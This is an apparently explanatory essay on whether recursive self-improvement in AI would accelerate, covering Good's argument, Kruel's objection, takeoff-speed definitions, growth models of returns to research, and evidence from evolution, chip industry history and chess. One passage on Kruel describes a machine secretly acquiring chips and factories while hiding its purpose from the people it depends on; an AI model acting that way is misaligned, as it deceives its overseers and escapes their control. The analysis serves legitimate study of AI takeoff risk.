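# Hard Takeoff or Gradual Progress: Does Recursive Self-Improvement Pay for Itself?

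## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objection that it may not pay

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities grow ever faster, mainly because AI is improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. The idea is that people build a machine good enough at research to help design a better one, the better machine helps more, and the process repeats. Writers on AI usually call this loop recursive self-improvement.

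People disagree about whether such a loop would pay for itself, though few dispute that it can exist. Finding a better design takes computation, money and time, and the loop speeds up only if each gain in intelligence offsets these demands by enough to bring the next gain sooner. If it does, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months. Otherwise, progress can continue, but only as fast as people supply more chips, money and researchers. A separate question is whether an AI with its own goals would choose to spend its resources on becoming more intelligent or would use the intelligence it already has.

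### Good's argument and its missing step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in a few lines. Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than those that people design, and better than itself.
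4. An intelligence explosion then follows, and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe. A machine that is a much better designer than the people who built it ought to be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can design a better one may not be able to do so quickly and with few resources. Suppose the first machine needs twelve months to design its successor. If each generation halves the time, the next rounds take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole series fits inside two years. If each round instead takes 50% longer than the last, the rounds take twelve, eighteen, twenty-seven and about forty months. There is no explosion in this second series, even though every machine still designs a better one.

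Good did consider cost, though mostly that of the first machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but answered that "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the figure. He also cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative. This is an argument for building one such machine, with no indication of what later ones would cost.

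The falling cost that the argument depends on does appear in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), as something to ask the machine for. Good imagined first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a "baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and "far more economical" design. Good also considered a ceiling on machine intelligence, and noted that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. His guess for the date was 1978; by 1965 he said only that such a machine was more likely than not within the century. Neither prediction came true, which counts against his sense of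 the difficulty more than against the form of the argument.

Later writers stated the missing step explicitly. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called it a "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated Good's argument in terms of growth rates and asked what return comes from investing thought in producing more and better thought. Economists now treat the step as something to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it may not if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

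### Kruel's objection

The doubt is older than the economists' models. Alexander Kruel (2011) set it out in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. He posted there as XiXiDu and published a series of interviews about AI risk under that name from 2011 to 2013. Gyrodiot (2020) collected them in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*.

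The first part of Kruel's objection addresses the step missing from Good's argument. Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight that helps its owner find things nobody knew to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the remaining discoveries may also lie further apart as the easy ones run out. An explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than those gaps. Kruel suspected the opposite, that each increase in intelligence makes the next one require more computation and a longer search for the next big idea.

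If the computation and time needed to find a gain in intelligence vastly outweigh the gain, more intelligence would be a poor instrumental goal (a means to other goals), and a perfectly rational agent might do better not to seek it. It could instead use its existing intelligence to pursue its terminal goals (things it wants for their own sake) or work on other improvements, such as more efficient sensors.

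Kruel hedged both parts and offered no measurements. He thought nobody knows whether more intelligence is worth having or whether it "quickly hits diminishing returns", and that the known advantages of intelligence over blind evolution did not justify putting the chance of an explosion easily above one per cent. Some of his supporting points have aged badly. He asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a commenter could later answer that one had. He also argued that before a machine could improve itself, it would have to acquire chips and factories using only the intelligence it started with, while hiding its purpose from the people it relied on. That is a real difficulty for a machine plotting alone in secret, but much less of one when a company wants the improvement and buys the chips.

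A commenter on the post gave a reason, which Kruel had left out, why self-improvement might get harder as it proceeds. Laying out a circuit and managing a computer's memory both involve problems related to well-known hard puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Computer scientists know no method that solves every large case of these problems efficiently, and most believe that none exists, so a machine redesigning its own hardware and software might soon hit diminishing returns. The commenter added that the cases that come up in practice may be far easier than the worst ones. Muehlhauser (2012), answering a similar argument from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, agreed with him about the mathematics but denied that it mattered much, because an explosion in Muehlhauser's sense requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans,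 not that it find perfect solutions. That seems right, but it leaves open how long imperfect solutions take to find.

One part of Kruel's argument can hold without the other. A laboratory may keep improving its models at great expense even if no model has the goal of being improved, in which case the only question is whether the research repays its cost. Conversely, an agent might find that self-improvement is worthwhile but that acting now is better.

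### Three claims under one name

Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement runs together three claims:

- AI helps to build AI.
- That help makes progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs.
- The acceleration is abrupt.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. The claim that AI helps improve AI is already true when an engineer uses a model to write code for training the next one, and it would still be true if progress were slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies contribute to their own improvement in a similar way.

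Acceleration without growth in outside inputs is a far stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as AI gets better, while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In a savings account that earns a steady five per cent, the balance gains more pounds every year, but its growth rate never changes. If the saver also pays in more each month, the balance grows faster, but the deposits cause the extra growth. Self-sustaining acceleration would be like an account whose interest rate rises as the balance grows, with no new deposits. AI companies have been adding very large amounts of chips and staff, so a steepening curve of AI progress cannot by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

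Abruptness is a matter of how much changes in how little time. A self-sustaining acceleration could begin so gently that it took decades to become dramatic. A jump could also come with no feedback at all, from one lucky invention. The research group AI Impacts measures jumps by the years of past progress they equal: if a score has risen two points a year and a single product lifts it by twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing enough to raise its chance above the very low rate for technologies in general, while conceding that many thinkers disagree. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

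These differences are easy to miss because writers use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list three. Some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI models to their own improvement, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some to an AI that develops its successor with no human help. According to Cunningham's survey of definitions, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic uses two versions in one newsletter, a "maximalist" one in which AI designs its own successor and a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories' productivity compounds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also connects the term to speed, since it describes self-improvement that continues long enough to end in an intelligence explosion.

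Full autonomy is separate from all three claims because it concerns who does the work, not how fast the work goes. An AI laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down as ideas became harder to find, and one with a fixed human staff could in principle speed up. Recursive self-improvement can be defined broadly, as AI contributing to more capable AI that then contributes more, as long as anyone using that definition also states how strong the feedback is.

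"Intelligence explosion" also has several meanings. Muehlhauser's requires only that a program end up vastly better than humans. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a feature of certain equations and hardly a forecast. The ordinary meaning lies between these two and refers to growth that keeps getting faster mainly because AI is improving AI.

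### Hard takeoff and gradual progress

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, while gradual progress takes years and people can see each stage before the next arrives. Writers draw these boundaries differently. AI Impacts cites Bostrom's ranges of minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A takeoff lasting months, which some writers call hard, is therefore moderate by his definition.

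In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using economic output to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year one. If the one-year doubling comes before the four-year one, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, so even Christiano's slow case would be the fastest growth in history.

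The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the point with a worked example. It assumes that AI does the same work as people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Four years before that year began, AI stood at about one per cent of human output. Over those four years, AI growth alone almost doubles total output, and ordinary human growth completes the doubling. This therefore counts as "slow" under the test, even though AI goes from about one per cent of total output to three-quarters in five years.

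For this reason some people would drop the word "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, another LessWrong post, objects that Christiano's followers mean a smooth or continuous takeoff, which may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one. The test is also limited because it measures only output. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its effect on the world grows. A laboratory could have a vastly superhuman system for months before the growth figures changed.

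### Compute, efficiency and capability

To judge whether the loop is worthwhile, we have to identify its inputs and outputs. The main input besides people is compute, the amount of calculation that chips perform. Training compute is used to turn an untrained model into a finished one. Experimental compute is used for small trials to find out which training methods work. Inference compute is used whenever the finished model performs a task, including research. All three require chips, so a company with a fixed stock that devotes more of it to one use has less for the others. In these terms, Kruel's worry about the resources needed to search for a better design was about experimental and inference compute.

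Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026, measured by the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. They offer this as a simple measure and note that a fuller account would consider what models can do beyond predicting text, and whether a method's benefit depends on the size of the model.

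Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency raises it as much as doubling training compute. A company can raise effective compute by buying more chips or by developing better algorithms, but if its stock of chips is fixed, only the algorithms can keep improving through AI research.

The output, capability, is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, of different difficulty into one score. This allows comparison between models tested on different benchmarks, but the points have no natural unit, so the score alone doesn't show how much more research a model ten points higher will do. METR's time horizon does have a unit, because it measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate by how long the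 task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take such a person two hours, however long the model itself spends on them. Whether that success carries over to research, which is less tidy, depends on how closely the test tasks resemble it.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

AI companies' records of how much code and research their models produce are evidence about whether AI helps to build AI. Another source of evidence is measurements of uplift, the factor by which using AI raises a researcher's or engineer's output. But a large uplift does not show that acceleration is self-sustaining, because the problems may have become harder by the same factor or more.

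Growth models show how strong the feedback would have to be for that claim to hold, while statistical studies of past research and experiments with AI systems doing research indicate how strong it is. Evolution and the history of industry offer looser comparisons. Evidence on chips, data and experiment time also matters, because a shortage of any of these could weaken feedback that was strong at first. Simulations and expert forecasts use assumptions about the feedback to estimate how abrupt the change would be, in months or years, and they are only as good as those assumptions. Answering Kruel's question about the rational agent takes all of this evidence, to estimate what self-improvement would require, as well as an account of the agent's goals and how long it has to achieve them.

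## Growth models: when one improvement speeds up the next

Good's argument left out how hard each new design would be to find. A growth model can quantify that difficulty. Economists first built such models to explain how research makes whole economies richer, and Cunningham and colleagues apply economist Charles Jones's 1995 version to AI. It is a crude model of an AI laboratory, in which research effort produces algorithmic efficiency, but it shows how much a gain in efficiency would have to add to research for the next gain to come sooner.

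### The equation

Write A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research input, which for the moment means the number of human researchers. In the Jones model, leaving out a constant that only sets the units, A improves at this rate:

rate of improvement = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel. Two teams may run the same experiment, or one may have to wait for the other's result. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much improvement, because 2^0.6 is about 1.5.

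The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = R^λ / A^β

Suppose β is 0.5. Each time A doubles, A^β rises by about 41 per cent, so the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 29 per cent. If β were zero, ideas would never get harder to find, and a fixed staff could keep A growing at a steady rate for ever.

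To keep the growth rate steady, a company has to add researchers fast enough for R^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of R then supports λ/β doublings of A, a ratio called r, the returns to research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, so ten doublings of research input bring twelve doublings of efficiency. (When R grows steadily, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of doublings of A for each doubling of cumulative research.) As long as people do all the research, no value of r makes growth feed on itself. If β is above zero and the company stops hiring, growth slows.

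β might be high for at least two reasons, and AI would change only one of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which uses φ for 1−β as defined here, separates the "burden of knowledge" from "fishing out". The burden of knowledge is the growing amount that a person must learn before reaching the edge of a field. An AI that can take in much more of the literature than any human might escape it. Fishing out means that earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas, so an AI would also be left with the harder ones. Values of β measured on human researchers may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic for AI. But Kruel's worry that discoveries lie further and further apart is about fishing out, which greater intelligence does not remove.

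### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, R doubles whenever A doubles. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, rests on this assumption. Putting A in place of R gives:

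growth rate = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If the two are equal, growth stays steady. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even with AI doing all the work. Since r is λ/β, the threshold for acceleration is r = 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. However, the range of r that Forethought considers plausible, 0.4 to 3.6, includes values both below and above 1.

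The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that R rises one for one with A. A measures how efficiently a company can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers it can employ depends on how cheaply it can run one, and the two need not improve together. A company might also use better algorithms to make its AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. "Twice as smart" has no clear meaning, and nobody knows whether one such researcher is worth two, ten or a hundred ordinary ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe the returns to intelligence as poorly understood, and they prefer to measure how research responds to better AI without first settling how intelligence works.

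### Ten doublings at different values of r

With a growth rate of A^(λ−β), each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Because β equals λ/r, the same factor can take this form:

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

Forethought also uses this formula, but lowers both λ and r to account for a fixed supply of experimental compute. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months, the pace Forethought assumes for recent software progress. Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

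| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.11 times | 7.6 months | about 50 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times | 1.6 months | about 22 months |
| 2.0 | 0.81 times | 0.5 months | about 14 months |

At r = 1.2, Forethought's median estimate, the company's acceleration is self-sustaining, but the thousandfold gain takes almost two years, less than eight months sooner than at r = 1. The first three doublings take 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 months, an acceleration that would be hard to distinguish from noise in real data. Passing the threshold does not by itself give a hard takeoff. Even if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0 and r infinite), ten doublings would still take between eight and nine months, because λ limits how much the extra researchers add.

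The starting speed matters as much as r, because every figure in the table scales with the length of the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training efficiency doubled every nine months on average from 2019 to 2026. If the first doubling took that long, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take 67 months. Automation could also shorten the first doubling, since a company that replaces a few hundred researchers with a vast number of AI ones would suddenly increase R. Forethought's median guess is that this jump would make software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about eleven days, and all ten would take less than three months at r = 1.2 and a little over six months at r = 0.8.

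In that last case, where r = 0.8, progress slows down from the first day. But it starts so fast that efficiency would double twenty times over two years, a gain of about a millionfold, before the pace fell back to where it was before the jump. (This assumes that a millionfold gain is available.) So a hard takeoff could happen without self-sustaining acceleration if automating research brought a large enough jump at the start. Economists often say that growth "fizzles out" when r is below one. That is true in the long run, but progress could still be very fast during the first year.

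### Why the infinity is not literal

At r = 1.2 the successive doublings take 3 months, 2.8 months, 2.6 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 45 months. In the model, the company therefore completes infinitely many doublings by about month 45. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type II explosion. In their Type I explosion the growth rate also rises without limit, but the growing quantity stays finite at every date.

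A cannot really become infinite, because it is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a model takes 10^28 calculations to train, a figure Forethought uses as an illustration, then after 94 doublings the same capability would need less than one calculation. In the example, the AI researchers would also have only about three and a half hours for the 94th doubling, in which to think of an improvement, test it and train a new model. The equation includes no minimum time for an experiment and no limit on how efficient an algorithm can be, so growth continues well past the point where either limit would stop it. Forethought fixes this by adding a ceiling and lowering r a little with each doubling, so that progress stops when software reaches the ceiling.

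The threshold still matters, because when r is above one, growth speeds up until it reaches some limit. The practical effect depends on how many doublings remain before that limit and how long each one takes.

### Adding up the loops

If AI does only part of the research, R may rise by much less than A. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that covers this case. They draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows run from each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay the same.

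Efficiency (A) affects the rate of improvement through two paths. The first is direct, with elasticity 1−β, because the ideas researchers already have affect how easily they find more. The second runs through AI, since better algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to research effort and so produces more improvement. Multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding the results gives the total elasticity. If the total is more than one, a one per cent rise in A raises the rate of improvement by more than one per cent, so the percentage growth rate of A also rises.

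For example, let β be 0.5 and λ 0.6 again. The direct path contributes 0.5. Suppose that each one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by two per cent, and each one per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.25 per cent. Effort then rises by 0.5 per cent, and multiplying by λ gives 0.3 for the path through AI. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows even though r is 1.2. If AI did all the research and effort rose one for one with efficiency, the path through AI would contribute 0.6 and the total would be 1.1, so growth would speed up. Growth holds steady when a one per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.83 per cent to research effort.

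In general, r multiplied by the response of research effort to efficiency must be greater than one. This reduces to r > 1 when that response is exactly one. The response probably grows as AI takes over more of the work, so a laboratory can start below the threshold and cross it later. From a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

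Two fields of research can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of training AI and the efficiency of running it as separate stocks, each built up by its own research. Better training makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds ways to run AI with less compute. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, some of whom work on training. Suppose the feedback loops within training research add up to 0.8 and those within research on running efficiency add up to 0.7. Both totals are below one, so neither field would accelerate on its own. Together they accelerate if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls from one, which is 0.2 times 0.3, or 0.06. If a one per cent gain in training efficiency speeds up research on running efficiency by 0.3 per cent, and a one per cent gain in running efficiency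 speeds up training research by 0.25 per cent, the product of the links is 0.075, which is enough for the two fields to accelerate.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the condition for accelerating growth with any number of fields. They collect all the links between fields in a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops. Growth accelerates when that number exceeds one. Studying training algorithms alone may therefore not be enough to rule out an acceleration, because progress in other fields may strengthen a loop that looks too weak on its own.

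### Acceleration in narrow capabilities only

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Treating capability as one quantity, as this section has so far, assumes that the two improve together. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the self-improvement loop, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while most of what people want from AI improves at an ordinary pace.

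Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and on whether that share changes. In the example with r = 1.2, the growth rate of A rises by about 7 per cent with every doubling. If each doubling also cut the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 10 per cent, growth in broad capabilities would keep slowing even as A accelerated.

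This could happen if AI surpassed people at tuning algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change has worked, but lacked the data to learn less tidy work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it mainly in fields where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. They add that a narrow acceleration could become broad. An AI that is only good at optimisation might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve its abilities everywhere else.

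In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly distinguished cognitive from physical tasks. In one of their examples, an AI improves its own cognition without limit, but the direct effect on output may be modest because output also needs physical work. The economy explodes only if the AI can also use its intelligence to speed up innovation in physical work, an ability the example assumes.

### Growth spurts

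A real acceleration can also stop. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, of which 90 go to a process that AI is good at improving and 10 to one that it cannot improve. The first time AI halves the compute needed for the larger process, the total falls from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82 per cent. The fifth halving reduces the total only from about 15.6 to 12.8, a gain of 22 per cent. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, however much AI improves the larger process, because the other 10 units remain.

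Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. At the start, the process that AI can improve accounts for 90 per cent of the cost, so nearly all the progress in it feeds back into better AI. After its cost has halved five times, it accounts for only 22 per cent, and a loop that was above the threshold may have fallen below it. The spurt continues only if AI starts to improve the other process as well.

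A spurt can end even earlier if the part that AI improves is already close to perfect. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of what the chip can do, better ones can at most double the speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have far more room to improve. AI will probably help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more to test. If so, early reports of dramatic AI-led improvements could come disproportionately from the parts of the work where gains run out first.

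The same thing can happen within the research process. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole project. For example, if an AI writes experimental code instantly but people still need a week to decide which experiment to run, the project will still take at least a week.

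### When AI revenue buys more compute

The loops described so far assume a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies can spend their revenue on more compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this economic loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more data and more compute for training, experiments and inference. The data and training compute improve the next model directly, while the experimental and inference compute speed up the search for better algorithms.

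These channels add to the feedback from better algorithms. Suppose, hypothetically, that the algorithm loop has a strength of 0.7, and that progress accelerates when the total strength exceeds one. If buying training compute and data adds 0.2, and buying compute for research adds 0.15, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates, which it would not do with a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower. A company can put a better algorithm on its existing chips as soon as the algorithm works. To turn a better model into more chips, it has to find customers, collect their money, order the hardware, wait for a factory to make it, and find a building with enough power to run it. An acceleration that depended on this loop would probably look like gradual progress, spread over years and visible in company accounts and construction sites. But the economic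 loop also relieves the shortage of compute that might stall the faster, algorithmic loop.

It is also unclear how much of today's spending belongs to the loop. In the savings-account comparison, chips bought with AI revenue are interest left in the account, while chips bought with investors' money are more like new deposits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. If investors put in more money because the models have improved, that money is part of the loop too, but the loop then depends on how much they expect AI to earn, which may change.

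In Davidson and colleagues' model, research in one field helps other fields, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, they found that automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years, though "singularity" here again means the point at which the equation goes to infinity.

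Much of this goes back to Aghion, Jones and Jones. In one of their examples, machines do all the research. New ideas raise output, the economy spends part of that output on more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. Machines therefore replace R, with λ equal to one, and growth explodes if β is less than one. This is the same condition as before, r > 1, but the extra research input comes from buying more machines rather than from running more AI on the same chips.

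They also found that growth can explode before AI does every task. Suppose that machines do half the tasks in ordinary production and half the tasks in research, and that β is 0.5. Growth still explodes if a one per cent improvement in ideas raises output by more than 0.5 per cent. In an annotated copy of the published chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the proof as wrong. Phil Trammell, another economist, found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, so the result stands. Charles Jones also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that he calls elegant.

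The result's weak point is its economic assumption that extra machines can always make up for a shortage of people, if less and less effectively. If they cannot, the scarce input limits growth, and an explosion requires machines to take over every task. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that they cannot. Partial automation can still help, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on the shrinking set of tasks that machines cannot do. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is faster than before but steady. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, so the disagreement becomes one about how quickly AI can take over the last tasks, which are the hardest to automate.

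The history of computing is a reason not to extrapolate from the fastest-improving part of an economy to the whole. Aghion and colleagues compared Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943, with the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight in 2016, and found that calculation had become about 10^11 times as fast. Economic growth did not accelerate over the same period and may have slowed.

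## Evidence from evolution, industry and game-playing programs

A major unknown in the growth equation is how fast ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Long before anyone tried to measure this for AI, writers on both sides of the debate looked for evidence in the brains of human ancestors, the research budgets of the chip industry and the strength of chess programs. Each case gives a curve of improvement against effort. Applying that curve to an intelligence explosion requires asking how it would have looked if the brains, chips or chess programs had supplied the effort themselves.

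### Hominid brains

Yudkowsky's main historical argument in 2013 drew on human ancestry. If natural selection had found each improvement in hominid brains much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By his rough estimates, the earlier step took 3.2 million years and the later one 1.8 million. He admitted that these species are arbitrary markers, so he relied more on brain size, which he thought had grown at a steady or somewhat increasing rate.

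Yudkowsky also argued that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so its benefits must justify that use. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent instead of 20, and further thinking brought little advantage, natural selection would favour a smaller brain. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that better brain "algorithms" had made extra brain tissue more worth the energy it used.

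The energy that large brains need also counts against Yudkowsky's argument. Most animals never evolved such brains, presumably because the benefit of extra neurons would not have justified the extra food. Human brains did not keep growing either. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have now, and Yudkowsky granted that the returns to bigger brains may have levelled off in recent evolution. The earlier growth could also have come from a better food supply. If hunting and cooking gave hominids more calories, their brains could have grown without any improvement in design.

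A further difficulty is that selection on brains probably became stronger as hominids came to rely on their intelligence, so steady growth would mean falling returns. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of genetics limits how far returns can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06 per cent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, or about two million years. Had returns fallen that far, brain evolution would nearly have stopped. However, the limit applies to fitness, and Yudkowsky noted that sexual selection could have richly rewarded slight gains in intelligence.

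Even if his reading is right, it supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. Suppose that brain size measures intelligence, and that a constant effort by natural selection added the same amount every million years. If intelligence supplies the effort instead, so that a mind twice as intelligent improves itself twice as fast, then intelligence grows at a constant percentage rate, which is the borderline case, r = 1. For the percentage rate to rise, the "somewhat faster" version of the curve would have to be right, and Yudkowsky himself said that stronger selection could account for the difference.

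Brain size may well understate the gain. A person is surely more than four times as good at research as a chimpanzee, and Yudkowsky thought most of the difference lay in the algorithms, but nobody has a unit for research ability. Some of the gap also comes from language, which lets people accumulate knowledge over generations. The gain from language might come only once, although Yudkowsky pointed out that the printing press brought large further gains long after people could speak and write.

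### The research behind Moore's law

Industry provides better numbers. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites this result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a case of fishing out, which better researchers cannot prevent.

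The 18-fold fall in research productivity is less discouraging than it seems, because the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of nearly three million over the same period. At one doubling every two years, that number doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, so each doubling of research supported about five doublings of transistor numbers. In the growth model, r was therefore about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. If research effort had risen in step with transistor numbers, it would have far outweighed the growing difficulty.

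Yudkowsky had described such a loop without that correction. If human engineers double computing speed in 18 months, then engineers running on those computers would double it in 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe the figures, but thought they contained an important hint. If the first doubling takes two years, the series ends after 48 months. Allowing for the eighteen-fold rise in research extends this to about 56 months, or about 84 if λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples of wasted parallel effort.

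The calculation leaves out more important factors. Doubling the number of transistors doubles the number of researchers only if there is software that can use the chips to do research, and each new generation of chips needs a factory. Thorstad adds that new plants cost billions of dollars and that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. An r of 5 over the last 21 doublings therefore does not guarantee the same r over the next 21.

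It is not typical of other industries either. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991 after inflation, yet crop yields grew 15 per cent more slowly. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for fewer than one in the 2000s. Extra research kept the pace of progress steady in chips but not in crop yields. Because industries differ this much, we cannot use their history to determine a value of r for AI software.

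### What counts as a linear gain

Chess seems to offer a more direct measure, because researchers can give the same kind of program more computation and see how much better it plays. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad summarises their finding as exponential growth in computing power for only linear gains in performance. He concludes that for intelligence to grow explosively, the resources behind it would have to grow even faster.

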